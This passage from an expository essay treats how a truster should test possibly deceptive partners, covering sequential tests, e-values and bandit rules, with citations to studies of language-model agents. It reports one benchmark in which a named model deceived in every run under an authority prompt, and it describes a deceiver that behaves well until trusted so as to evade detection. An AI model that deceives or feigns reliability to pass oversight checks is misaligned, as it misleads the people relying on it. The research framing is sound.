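| 3 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 3.0 | **12.0** | 72.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 11.6 | 73.6 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 11.0 | **74.0** |
| 7 | 0.8 | 10.3 | 73.8 |

The best number of tests is 2 for T = 8, 4 for T = 20, 6 for T = 100 and 9 for T = 1,000. A truster with more time should test more, but the tests take up a smaller share of the rounds, falling from a quarter when T is 8 to 6% when T is 100. Without any test the truster breaks even on average, because it gains as much from the four honest partners in every five as it loses to the one deceiver.

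Doctors planning a clinical trial have a similar problem when a disease is rare, because every patient in the trial is one fewer to benefit from its result. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) works through a case with 100 patients. An established treatment works half the time, and the new one's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The best trial has 9 patients, and in larger populations the best size grows with the square root of the number of patients. If nobody knows when the work will end, but the chance of its ending stays constant, the best size grows with the square root of the expected number of patients.

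The best trial size grows much faster than the number of tests in the deadline example. With 10,000 patients, the trial should include about 100, whereas a truster with 10,000 rounds and two known types of partner should test only 13 times. If success rates can take any value, some treatments are only slightly better or worse than the established one, and identifying them takes many observations. When many patients remain, even a slight difference is worth finding. A truster whose possible partners range from very reliable to very unreliable, with many in between, faces a problem more like the doctors' and should test for longer than the two-type calculation suggests.

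### What wrong inputs cost

The truster may estimate π, L and d poorly, but in the running example most errors add only a few units to its expected cost. π and L enter the formula only as a product, so misjudging either by the same factor has the same effect. If the truster overestimates L by a factor of four, it watches six interactions instead of four and its expected cost rises from 5.25 to 6.31 units. If it underestimates L by a factor of four, it watches two and the cost rises to 7.00. Taking d to be 0.1 instead of 0.5 leads to seven interactions and a cost of 7.16. At these stakes, skipping testing altogether is a much worse mistake. A truster that believed only one partner in a hundred was a deceiver would skip it and lose 20 units on average.

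Errors in d are much more serious when the stakes are higher. The next table shows what happens when the truster gets one input wrong by a factor of five, with L = 10,000 and a true deception rate of 0.1.

| What the truster assumes | Interactions | Actual expected cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 51 | 60.3 | – |
| L five times too high | 66 | 67.9 | 7.6 |
| L (or π) five times too low | 36 | 81.1 | 20.8 |
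| d five times too low (0.02) | 183 | 183.0 | 122.7 |
| d five times too high (0.5) | 10 | 707.4 | 647.1 |

Overestimating the deception rate is by far the worst of these mistakes. After ten clean interactions, the truster in the last row puts the chance that its partner is a deceiver at about 1 in 4,000, when it is 8%. An error in L matters less than an error in d, because d affects the number of interactions directly, while L is inside a logarithm and changes it only modestly. Watching for too long wastes c on each unnecessary interaction, but stopping too early leaves the truster exposed to a loss that each further interaction would have reduced.

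A truster that is unsure about d should minimise its average cost over the possible values of d, rather than its cost at the average d. Suppose it thinks 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely, with L still at 10,000. If it plans for the average rate, 0.3, it watches 18 interactions, and its expected cost is about 168 units. If it minimises the average of the two costs, it watches 44, and its expected cost is about 54 units. Watching 44 interactions is close to the best choice for d = 0.1, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the deceivers that are harder to catch.

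Estimates of d can also be wrong because conditions change. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of language-model agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash deceived in 24 of 24 runs when a notice from an authority arrived at the start, but in 12 of 23 when it arrived two turns later. A truster relying on the first figure would think one interaction was enough. If the second rate applied, stopping after one interaction would roughly double the truster's expected cost in the running example, from 5.0 to 10.6 units.

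Halving the number of interactions from 51 to 26 in the high-stakes example raises the cost from 60 to 155. Sample size matters less in one of Hald's models of factory inspection, where any sample between half and double the best size kept the avoidable cost within about 14% of its minimum. In that model, quality varies continuously from batch to batch, and the loss from wrong decisions falls only with the square root of the sample size, so a smaller sample adds little to it. When a truster faces two types of partner, the loss falls exponentially with the number of interactions. Hald also concluded that choosing the right model matters more than knowing its parameters precisely, and the difference between these two cases supports that.

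### When one observation is enough

Very few observations can be best, even when errors are common, if the truster has many decisions to make and observation takes time. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, asked how long people should think before choosing between two actions. In their model, a person imagines possible states of the world, sampled from accurate beliefs, and chooses the action that comes out best in most of them. Each sample takes time that the person could spend on further decisions. The aim is to earn as much as possible per unit of time over a long series of decisions.

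The best number of samples depends on how long the action takes compared with a sample. If a right choice earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, a single sample is best when the action takes less than ten times as long as a sample. If wrong choices carry no penalty, it is best not to sample at all unless the action takes at least twice as long as a sample. For example, someone with 100 seconds and one-second actions can make 100 random choices and get about 50 right. Taking a one-second sample before each choice would leave time for only 50 choices, so they would do no better even if all 50 were right.

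Vul and colleagues also found a peak like the one in n*. Additional samples are most useful when the better action is right about 70% of the time. When one action is almost certainly right, the first sample usually identifies it, and when the two are almost equally likely to be right, no amount of sampling helps much.

These results assume that sampling takes only time, that each sample is independent and accurate, and that the person starts by considering every level of difficulty equally likely. They also assume that the penalty for a wrong choice is never larger than the reward for a right one, which is seldom true of trust. To see how much this matters, suppose a truster in the deadline example gives each partner one ten-round job after n tests and then moves on to a new partner. If it rejects a partner, it moves on immediately. When the truster loses 4 units per round to a deceiver,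 it earns the most per round with three tests per partner. When it loses 1 unit, two tests are best, and when it loses nothing, it does equally well with one test or none.

The conclusion also fails for rare disasters. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, in which someone who imagines only one or two outcomes will probably not think of the chamber with the bullet. Similarly, a truster that checks one small job will probably not catch a partner that seldom deceives but does enormous damage when it does. People do seem to adjust to the stakes. Across 25 earlier experiments on guessing which of two options would pay, participants behaved as if they took more samples when doing so could earn them more money (a correlation of 0.61).

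These samples come from a person's own beliefs, whereas watching a partner provides evidence from outside. Vul and colleagues expected similar considerations to apply to both, and people do tend to stop early when they gather outside evidence. *A normative inference approach for optimal sample sizes in decisions from experience* describes experiments in which people could draw as often as they liked from two sets of payoffs before choosing one, but typically drew only a few times. They may have lost patience, so this does not show that they had found the optimal number.

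Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020), in *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions*, tested how people make this trade-off when deciding whether to trust someone. Each of 37 participants repeatedly received 6 euros to keep or hand to a partner, who would get four times as much and could either return half or keep everything. Participants could first look at up to 25 of the partner's past choices. The partners were in fact simulated. Participants looked at fewer choices when each look cost 5 cents and at more when the record was mixed, as a cost-benefit calculation would suggest. But in the model that best fitted their behaviour, participants keep looking until their uncertainty about the partner falls to a level they can tolerate. They tolerate more uncertainty when looking is expensive, but they do not weigh costs against benefits.

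Ma and colleagues also found that when looking was free, participants looked less if they expected the partner to learn how often they had looked. The most common belief among them was that more checking would make the partner less likely to return the money. If checking does offend partners, the truster should also include in c the lower chance that an honest partner will cooperate.

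## Deciding after each interaction whether to continue

A truster that fixes the number of interactions beforehand often keeps testing after it has learned the answer. In the running example, it plans four interactions, but half of the deceivers lie in the first, and the truster doesn't need the other three to reject them. If it stops at the first lie, it trusts and rejects the same partners as before with fewer tests. It still tests every honest partner four times, but it tests a deceiver only 1.875 times on average (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125). Since four in five partners are honest, the average number of tests falls from 4 to about 3.6, and the total expected loss falls from 5.25 units to 4.83.

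Stopping early also slightly reduces the number of interactions that longer plans use, because the truster no longer interacts with deceivers it has caught. With L = 10,000, the best maximum therefore rises from 10 interactions to 11.

The saving is small here because honest partners never err, so the truster cannot stop early with them. If honest partners sometimes err, the truster can stop early with both types. The earlier 13-interaction test, for e = 0.1 and d = 0.5, rejects a partner with four bad results. After the fourth bad result or the tenth good one, the remaining interactions cannot change the outcome. A truster that stops there needs 11.0 interactions on average with an honest partner and 7.9 with a deceiver. It still waits until the test's outcome is certain, though it needs only enough evidence to keep its errors below 5%.

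### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how much evidence is enough, using a method called the sequential probability ratio test. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* recounts that the United States' National Defense Research Committee asked for the findings in a restricted report, dated September 1943, to keep them from the enemy.

The truster starts with two hypotheses: the partner is honest and goes wrong at rate e, or it is a deceiver and goes wrong at rate d. After each interaction, it asks how much more likely the result was under the second hypothesis than under the first, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total, S:

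- after a bad result, S rises by ln(d/e)
- after a good result, S changes by ln((1 − d)/(1 − e)), which is negative.

The total S starts at zero. The truster also chooses the error rates it will accept, where α is the chance of rejecting an honest partner and β is the chance of trusting a deceiver. It rejects the partner when S reaches ln((1 − β)/α), trusts it when S falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise continues.

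For e = 0.1 and d = 0.5, each bad result adds ln 5 = 1.61 to the total and each good one subtracts 0.59. With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are ±ln 19, or ±2.94. Two bad results at the start bring the total to 3.22, and the truster rejects the partner. Six good results in a row at the start bring it to −3.53, and the truster accepts the partner. A bad result cancels almost three good ones, so a partner with one bad result needs eight good ones to earn trust.

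By Wald's identity, the average final value of S equals the average number of interactions times the average change per interaction. With an honest partner, S changes on average by 0.1 × 1.61 − 0.9 × 0.59 = −0.37 per interaction. If the test ended exactly on a threshold, S would end at −2.94 in 95% of cases and +2.94 in 5%, or −2.65 on average. Dividing −2.65 by −0.37 gives an expected length of about 7 interactions. With a deceiver, the average change is +0.51, which gives about 5. The fixed test takes 13 interactions with either partner.

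These lengths are slightly too low because S moves in jumps and usually passes a threshold instead of landing on it. Counting every possible sequence gives an average of 8.6 interactions with an honest partner and 6.5 with a deceiver. The additional evidence also makes the test more accurate than the truster asked for. It rejects 3.0% of honest partners and trusts 3.4% of deceivers.

Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's thresholds guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β, so one of them can exceed its target. Using ln(1/α) and ln β instead keeps both within their targets. In this example, that moves the thresholds to ±3.00, which makes a difference only in sequences of 20 results or more. Fischer and Ramdas also show how to enlarge each step as far as the error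 guarantee allows. In their simulations, this method needed fewer observations than Wald's version.

A simpler adjustment is to trust after five good results, which bring S to −2.939, just short of the −2.944 threshold. With this change, 4.8% of deceivers pass, which is still within the target, and the average number of interactions with an honest partner drops from 8.6 to 7.7.

### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

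Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that a sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true, among all tests with error rates at least as low. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) call this unexpectedly strong. A truster using such a test cannot reach a decision about deceivers sooner on average, even by taking longer to decide about honest partners, without making more errors.

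The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and have the same distribution, and that each hypothesis specifies that distribution completely. The truster must therefore know d and e. The theorem also applies to the test's actual error rates, here 3.0% and 3.4%, so a slightly less accurate test could be shorter and still meet the 5% targets.

Only the average length is guaranteed to be short, and about 8% of tests in the example run past 13 interactions with either type of partner. Tests take longest on average when the partner's true rate of bad results is about 27%, where S has no tendency to rise or fall, but even then they average only about 12 interactions. A truster with a deadline can stop after 13 interactions and decide by the sign of S. It then rejects 4.4% of honest partners and trusts 5.4% of deceivers.

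When the two rates are closer together, the test is longer but the saving is still large. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to language-model agents to detect whether an agent that used to complete 90% of its tasks has dropped to 80%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop, a fixed test needs about 109 trials. The paper puts the expected length of the sequential test at 52 trials if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it has got worse, but Wald's formula actually gives about 54 in both cases, a saving of about half.

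### How costs set the thresholds

If honest partners never err, the truster can repeat the earlier comparison of cost and saving after each interaction. Let P be the current chance that the partner is a deceiver. The truster should continue while the expected saving, PdL, is greater than the cost, c, and trust the partner once P falls to c/(dL). In the running example, this threshold is 2%, and P drops below it at the fourth clean interaction.

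This rule does not count money already spent. *The sequential probability ratio test* points out that the cost of earlier observations is lost whatever the truster does next, so another observation may be worth making even if the total cost already looks high.

When honest partners also err, the truster must calculate the *value of information*. This is the expected loss from the best decision it could make now, minus the expected loss from the best decision it could make after seeing one more result. The interaction is worth making if this value exceeds what the truster gives up to make it. It may also be worth making if it leads to further interactions that are valuable enough, so the truster has to plan ahead by working backwards from the last possible decision.

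Suppose that e = 0.1, d = 0.5, π = 0.2 and c = 1, and that the truster has time for at most two interactions. It loses 100 units if it trusts a deceiver and 30 if it rejects an honest partner. When it has to decide, its average loss is 100P if it trusts and 30(1 − P) if it rejects, so trusting has the lower average loss if P is below 23%.

| Results so far | Chance of a deceiver (P) | Cost of trusting | Cost of rejecting |
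|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.0% | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| good | 12.2% | 12.2 | 26.3 |
| bad | 55.6% | 55.6 | 13.3 |
| two good | 7.2% | 7.2 | 27.9 |
| one good, one bad | 41.0% | 41.0 | 17.7 |
| two bad | 86.2% | 86.2 | 4.1 |

After two interactions, the truster trusts a partner with two good results and rejects any other. This rule lets the truster work out whether to continue after one interaction. If the first result was good, trusting immediately costs 12.2 units. A second interaction has an 85% chance of a good result, which leaves a cost of 7.2, and a 15% chance of a bad one, which leaves a cost of 17.7. The average is 8.7, a saving of 3.5 units. The interaction itself costs one unit, so the truster should continue.

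If the first result was bad, the truster would reject the partner after either second result. The loss from rejecting would be 17.7 units after a good result and 4.1 after a bad one. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 13.3, the same as the loss from rejecting now. The second interaction would change the truster's beliefs but not its decision, so it has no value and the truster should reject the partner immediately. Any test that cannot change the decision also has no value, however accurate it is, though language models sometimes buy such tests.

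The first result is good 82% of the time. The truster then runs a second interaction and expects to lose 9.7 units in total from that point. If the first result is bad, it loses 13.3. Including the units spent on the first interaction, the plan's expected loss is 11.4 units, compared with 20 for trusting a stranger.

An interaction that would be worthless as the last one can be worth making if more can follow. After one bad result, three good ones would lower P to 18%, and the truster would then trust the partner. With no limit on interactions, the truster's average loss after an initial bad result is 8.6 units if it continues and 13.3 if it rejects the partner.

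If the number of interactions is unlimited, repeating the backward calculation until the answers stop changing gives two constant thresholds. The truster trusts the partner when P falls below about 4%, rejects it when P rises above about 81%, and continues in between. The share of deceivers affects where P starts but not the thresholds. For π = 0.2, the thresholds correspond to totals of −1.84 and +2.84 in Wald's test, so the rule derived from the costs is a sequential probability ratio test with different thresholds. The truster now trusts after four good results in a row and still rejects after two bad ones at the start.

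| Test | Average length, honest partner | Average length, deceiver | Honest partners rejected | Deceivers trusted | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 13 interactions | 13 | 13 | 3.4% | 4.6% | 14.7 |
| Wald's test, 5% targets | 8.6 | 6.5 | 3.0% | 3.4% | 9.6 |
| Cheapest fixed test, 5 interactions | 5 | 5 | 8.1% | 18.8% | 10.7 |
| Wald's test, thresholds set by cost | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9% | 10.6% | 8.5 |

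Deciding after each interaction reduces the expected loss more here than choosing the ideal thresholds does. Even with 5% error targets set without regard to losses, Wald's test has a lower expected loss than the best fixed test. Choosing the thresholds to minimize expected loss lowers it by about one more unit, mostly because the agent trusts sooner.

### Choosing service providers by the value of information

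Working backwards becomes impractical when the truster has many possible partners of many types, because the number of possible histories grows too fast. In *Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers*, Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2008) described a truster that holds a probability distribution over each provider's type and updates it by Bayes' rule after every job. To decide whom to hire next, the truster uses a shortcut: it assumes that one job would reveal a provider's type completely and estimates the value of that knowledge.

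Knowledge about a provider has value only if it changes the truster's choice. This happens if the current favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up, or if another provider turns out to be better than the favourite. In either case, the gain is the difference in payoff between the two providers. Otherwise, the gain is zero. The truster averages each provider's gain over its beliefs, adds the result to that provider's expected payoff, and hires the provider with the highest sum.

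For example, suppose the truster expects its favourite provider to earn 10 units per job, and another provider is equally likely to earn 15 or 1. The second provider's average is 8, but half the time the truster would discover an improvement of 5 over the favourite. This adds 2.5 to the average, for a total of 10.5, so the truster tries the second provider. If the truster already knew that this provider always earned 8, it would add nothing to the average and stay with the favourite.

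Teacy and colleagues tested the method in the Agent Reputation and Trust testbed, a simulated market used in an international competition. Clients pay agents 100 to appraise each painting, and agents can buy opinions from each other for 10 each. More accurate appraisers attract more clients. The researchers added 40 agents that only sold opinions: 5 with a typical error of 5% of a painting's value, 20 with 50% and 15 with 500%. In games of 100 rounds, the new strategy earned more than 1.6 times as much as any other, including the one that had won the competition in 2006 and 2007. A version that used the same beliefs but ignored the value of information came tenth out of eleven.

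The researchers chose this mix of sellers to reward exploration. In another experiment, in which good sellers were as common as middling ones, the new strategy did about as well as the previous winner, and its advantage appeared as good sellers became scarcer. The sellers they added also had a fixed quality, so the experiment does not show how well the method works against a partner that builds trust in order to betray it.

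The assumption that one job reveals everything also overstates what a truster learns. In the example with costs of 100 and 30, suppose a partner has a 2% chance of being a deceiver. Complete knowledge would be worth 2 units, the entire expected loss from trusting the partner. A single real interaction would be worth nothing, because even a bad result would raise the chance only to 9%, below the 23% at which the truster would reject the partner. The value of complete knowledge is still useful as an upper limit, because further testing cannot be worthwhile once that value falls below the cost of an interaction.

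### When the deception rate is unknown

Wald's test requires a value for d, and a wrong value can lead the truster to trust many deceivers. If the truster designs the test for d = 0.5 but deceivers deceive 30% of the time, it trusts about 40% of them, almost as many as it would with the 13-interaction test. Deciding after each interaction gives hardly any protection against this mistake.

One remedy is to average the likelihood over several possible rates. The statistician Herbert Robbins's *method of mixtures*, which *Optimal E-Values for Exponential Families* (2024) describes in general form, does this with a weight for each possibility. Suppose the truster considers rates of 0.3 and 0.5 equally likely. After b bad and g good results, it compares

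Λ = ½ (0.3/0.1)ᵇ (0.7/0.9)ᵍ + ½ (0.5/0.1)ᵇ (0.5/0.9)ᵍ

with Wald's thresholds of 19 and 1/19, without taking logarithms. A partner now needs ten good results in a row to earn trust instead of six, because nine are not enough to rule out the lower rate. Two bad results at the start give Λ = 17, which is no longer enough for rejection.

The test still rejects at most about 5% of honest partners. The limit on trusted deceivers applies only to the average over the two rates, so up to about 10% of deceivers with the lower rate could be trusted, which is still far below 40%. A truster that needs the 5% limit to hold for deceivers at each rate can set a lower threshold for trust, but the test will take longer.

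The truster can also update its estimate of the rate after each result and use that estimate to weigh the next one. *E-Values for Exponential Families* (2024) presents this "plug-in" method as the usual alternative to a mixture. Each estimate must use only earlier results, because the truster would overstate the evidence if a new result helped to set its own weight.

### When interactions are not independent

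If a partner's reports come in pairs and the second always repeats the first, six good results contain only three independent pieces of evidence. A deceiver with d = 0.5 then has a 1 in 8 chance of producing them, instead of 1 in 64. The simplest remedy is to count related results as one interaction. A truster that checks four figures from the same shop's accounts would add to its total only once.

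The error limits hold when rounds are independent, but they don't require independence. Without logarithms, Wald's test multiplies the evidence against the partner by 5 after a bad result and by 5/9 after a good one. For an honest partner with e = 0.1, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the evidence ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. *Multiscale Sequential Auditing of Quantile Regression with Point Masses* (2026) applies the same reasoning to dependent data. The guarantee holds if the average multiplier in each round, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 1. In the example, an honest partner's errors can therefore depend on one another, as long as its chance of an error is at most 10% in every round, whatever happened before.

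The matching guarantee against trusting deceivers requires a deceiver to have at least a 50% chance of producing a bad result in every round, whatever happened before. A deceiver that waits to deceive until it is trusted violates this condition, and no choice of thresholds will restore the guarantee.

If the truster has records of many earlier partners, it can learn the pattern of dependence instead of assuming one. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for language-model agents that work through a task in several steps, with another program scoring each step. The scores depend on one another, and their distribution is unknown. The researchers trained a classifier on past tasks with known outcomes to estimate, from all the scores so far, whether the task would fail, and converted its estimate into a likelihood ratio. To set the alarm threshold, they recorded the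 highest ratio in each successful task from a separate set of past tasks, and chose a threshold that few of these ratios exceeded.

To be 95% sure that the method stops no more than 5% of successful tasks, a user needs at least 59 past successes. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred past tasks worked well in practice. On one of their six datasets, stopping failing tasks early let the agent keep up to 90% of its accuracy while processing 80% of the text it otherwise would have. For a truster, the equivalent data would be complete records of partners that later proved honest or deceptive. The guarantee covers new honest partners only if they resemble the old ones.

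### Repeated looks at a fixed test

A truster may try to save interactions by applying a fixed test after each result. For e = 0.1, if the fixed tests are to reject at most 5% of honest partners, a partner must fail only with at least two bad results in up to 3 interactions, three in 4 to 8, or four in 9 to 13. A truster that applies the matching test after every interaction and rejects the partner at the first failure will reject 6.8% of honest partners by the 13th interaction. This is twice the rate of a single test after 13 interactions, because an honest partner has many chances to fail.

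The chance of a false positive grows with each check of the results. *Sequential Analysis* reports calculations by Peter Armitage and colleagues in which a 5% error rate rises to 14% after five equally spaced checks, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) found a similar increase when they simulated surveys in which the tested effect did not exist. They checked the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500, and an ordinary 5% test found an effect at some point in about 35% of the simulations.

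A truster that wants to check the results only a few times can apply a stricter threshold at each check. With two checks, a method by Stuart Pocock uses an error level of 2.94% at each to keep the total at 5%. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's calculations, which show that the level has to fall to about 1.07% with ten checks. The truster can also decide in advance how much of the total error it will allow by each stage, and then change the number and timing of its checks. But the results must not influence when it checks, because that would raise the error rate again.

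Wald's test allows the truster to check the evidence after every interaction, as do its modern relatives, which measure evidence with *e-values*. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the partner is honest, like the product of multipliers above. If the truster rejects the partner whenever the e-value reaches 20, it has at most a 5% chance of rejecting an honest partner.

E-values also let a truster resume a test that ended without a clear answer. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a scientist who tosses a coin 280 times and finds too little evidence to call it unfair. An ordinary test has by then used its whole 5% error allowance, so adding more tosses would exceed it. With e-values, the scientist can multiply the first e-value by the e-value from a new batch of tosses, even if the first result prompted the decision to continue. A truster could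 resume testing a partner it is unsure about in the same way, but it has to include every batch it collects, whatever the results.

A truster that decides after each interaction whether to continue needs stronger evidence at any given number of observations. Molitor and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 18,021 people about asylum seekers, which measured 27 effects. They could distinguish 24 of the effects from zero using ordinary intervals, and 20 using intervals that allow for continuous checking. The strongest effects were clear with either method, and continuous checking would have revealed one of them after about 400 respondents.

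## Choosing among several partners without rejecting good ones too early

In the last section, a truster that would lose 30 units by rejecting an honest partner kept testing until it was about 81% sure its partner was a deceiver. If the truster can easily find another partner, it loses only the interactions needed to test the new one, so it should give up much sooner.

Suppose the other figures stay the same (π = 0.2, d = 0.5, e = 0.1, c = 1, L = 100) and strangers never run out. The truster should drop a partner once the chance that it is a deceiver exceeds 20%, because any stranger is a better prospect. A bad result in one of the first three interactions pushes the chance above that level. If the first bad result comes in the fourth interaction, the chance is only 18%, so it hardly matters whether the truster stays. A simple rule, very close to the best, is to trust a partner after four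 good results in a row and replace it at the first bad one. Under this rule, the truster tests 1.9 partners on average and expects to lose 8.1 units, 5.8 from the interactions and 2.3 from the remaining risk that the trusted partner is a deceiver.

This rule rejects 34% of the honest partners it tests, compared with 2.9% when each rejection of an honest partner counted as a loss of 30 units. It is workable only while the truster has more strangers to try. With only three candidates, there is a 10% chance that none of them passes, and a truster that deals with the same small population for years will gradually run out of honest partners.

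Replacement also makes some evidence worthless, since a truster gains nothing by learning about a partner that is about to leave. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) includes 74 scenarios in which a language model could pay to test one of two contributors before a task began, knowing that one of them might later be replaced. A test was worth its price in 42 scenarios. In the other 32, either test cost more than it could save, but seven models still bought a total of 108 tests. All but one of these were of the contributor that would stay, which was the more useful one to test.

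### When the best record is luck

A truster that picks the candidate with the best record out of many can expect too much of that partner. Suppose it tests twenty partners five times each, and each behaves well 70% of the time. There is a 97% chance that at least one will have a perfect record, but that partner's next result is no more likely to be good than anyone else's.

The same problem affects error targets. If honest partners never err, a deceiver with d = 0.5 has a 3% chance of passing five interactions. With twenty such deceivers, the chance that at least one passes is 47%. To keep that chance below 5%, the truster can divide the 5% by twenty and test each candidate to an error level of 0.25%, which takes nine interactions per candidate instead of five.

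A truster that knows π and d doesn't need this correction to calculate the chance that a particular partner is a deceiver. In the running example, a partner with five clean results has a 0.8% chance of being a deceiver, however many others the truster has tested. The formula already accounts for lucky deceivers because it starts from deceivers' share of the population.

### Test each, then commit

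The simplest way to compare candidates is to test each the same number of times and rely on the one with the best record. Suppose one of two candidates is honest (e = 0.1) and the other is a deceiver (d = 0.5), but the truster doesn't know which is which. It tests each five times. The honest candidate gives 4.5 good results on average and the deceiver 2.5. The deceiver still has the better record 2.8% of the time, and the two tie 9.5% of the time. If the truster breaks ties with a coin toss, it chooses the deceiver in 7.6% of cases.

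The truster can do better by testing both candidates once per round and dropping one when it falls two good results behind. For instance, suppose both candidates give good results in the first and third rounds, but only candidate A does in the second and fourth. A is then two ahead, so the truster drops B after eight interactions.

In each round, the honest candidate gains on the deceiver with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% and loses ground with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. In the other half of the rounds, the difference stays the same. The honest candidate is therefore nine times as likely to gain as to lose ground, and the error rate, which is the chance that the deceiver gets k results ahead first, is 1/(1 + 9ᵏ).

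| Procedure | Interactions in total | Chance of choosing the deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Test each 3 times | 6 | 14.1% |
| Test each 5 times | 10 | 7.6% |
| Test each 7 times | 14 | 4.3% |
| Drop a candidate 1 behind | 4.0 on average | 10.0% |
| Drop a candidate 2 behind | 9.8 on average | 1.2% |
| Drop a candidate 3 behind | 15.0 on average | 0.1% |

The second procedure stops early when the difference is obvious, as Wald's test does, so with about ten interactions it makes less than a sixth as many mistakes.

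*Guaranteed Fixed-Confidence Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) adds a shortcut to this rule. The shortcut drops a candidate that fails in all of the first few rounds while another succeeds in all of them. In the example, if the truster normally waits for a difference of three but applies the shortcut after two rounds, it saves about one interaction in fifteen, and the error rate rises from 0.14% to 0.36%.

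Counting the difference works well here because the two candidates are so different. A truster that cannot assume such a large gap can use the procedure in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. The truster puts a confidence interval around each candidate's success rate and drops a candidate when its whole interval lies below another's. With the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound at 95% confidence, separating rates of 90% and 50% takes about 47 interactions with each candidate, and more after allowing for repeated checks.

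Comparing partners can also waste interactions when they are about equally good. With π = 0.2, 64% of pairs consist of two honest partners. If both err 10% of the time, the rule that waits for a difference of two takes 44 interactions on average to choose between them. *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (2024) avoids this by choosing at random once the remaining candidates are too close to be worth separating.

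In another 4% of pairs, both candidates are deceivers, so comparing their records will always select a deceiver. The truster therefore needs a minimum standard as well as a comparison. If it only wants an honest partner, not the best one available, testing candidates one at a time and accepting the first that passes will often take fewer interactions.

Both procedures end with a commitment, so the truster cannot reconsider when later results are disappointing. This is a drawback if it will use the partner many times. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (2016) shows that in the long run, strategies that finish testing before they commit lose about twice as much as the best strategies that mix testing and use. The comparison treats a bad result as equally harmful during testing and afterwards, so it applies less well when the tests are small jobs and the real work is valuable.

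### Why a wrong rejection lasts

Suppose a truster tests the same honest partner and deceiver once each, then always uses whichever has the higher average. There is a 5% chance that the honest partner fails its test and the deceiver passes. The truster will then use the deceiver forever, because the honest partner's average stays at zero and the deceiver's one success keeps its average above zero.

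The opposite mistake, trusting a deceiver, corrects itself because the truster keeps getting evidence about a partner it trusts, which it doesn't get about one it has rejected. If both partners pass and the truster happens to pick the deceiver, the first deception lowers the deceiver's average and the truster switches.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a truster following this rule can keep losing at a constant rate indefinitely. It also reports early commitment in language models. For each of fifty arithmetic questions, a model saw the records of two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and chose which to ask. Over 30 runs, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, all from 2025 or earlier, tended to give nearly all the questions to one helper, often the worse one.

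One remedy is to favour partners that the truster knows little about. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus to each partner's success rate:

score = success rate + √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the truster has used that partner. Suppose that after twenty rounds one partner has succeeded in 10 of 14 attempts and the other in 3 of 6. Their scores are 0.71 + 0.46 = 1.18 and 0.50 + 0.71 = 1.21, so the truster tries the second partner again despite its worse record. The bonus shrinks as the truster uses a partner and grows slowly while it does not, so no partner is out of the running for good.

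Choi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B choose between two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. In 50% of runs, the model was mostly using the worse helper by the end. This fell to 23% when the prompt included the UCB formula and to zero when a program calculated the scores for the model.

Ordinary work can provide the same evidence about a doubtful partner as a separate test. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an agent planning a delivery can reserve the routes of two advisers or rely on one. Reserving both has a slightly lower expected cost at first, 1.837 units against 1.860. But the agent then learns only whether at least one route worked, not whether a particular adviser was right. Over three rounds, relying on one adviser has a total cost of 8.681 units, compared with 9.282 for reserving both.

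### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls the bias that results from this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*. Anyone who repeats what has worked and avoids what has not will be biased against options that at first seem worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options. An honest partner who has an accident early on is such an option for a truster.

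The effect occurs even if the learner keeps trying an option after a bad start, but fewer times than after a good one. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average payoff was positive but only once more if it was negative. Payoffs vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average +1, the ten later ones bring the expected final average down to about +0.17. If the first two average −1, the single later payoff brings it up only to −0.67. Across all possible starts, which are equally likely to be good or bad, the expected final average is −0.14, and the final average is negative 59% of the time.

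A truster that uses Bayes' rule can still underestimate partners. Denrell proves that such learners are right on average but that, with normally distributed payoffs, most of them underestimate an option if they sample it more after a good start. The few who overestimate it are wrong by a larger amount. In the replacement example, the truster correctly calculates that a partner with a bad first result has a 56% chance of being a deceiver. The other 44% of partners with a bad first result are honest, but the truster never finds out which ones.

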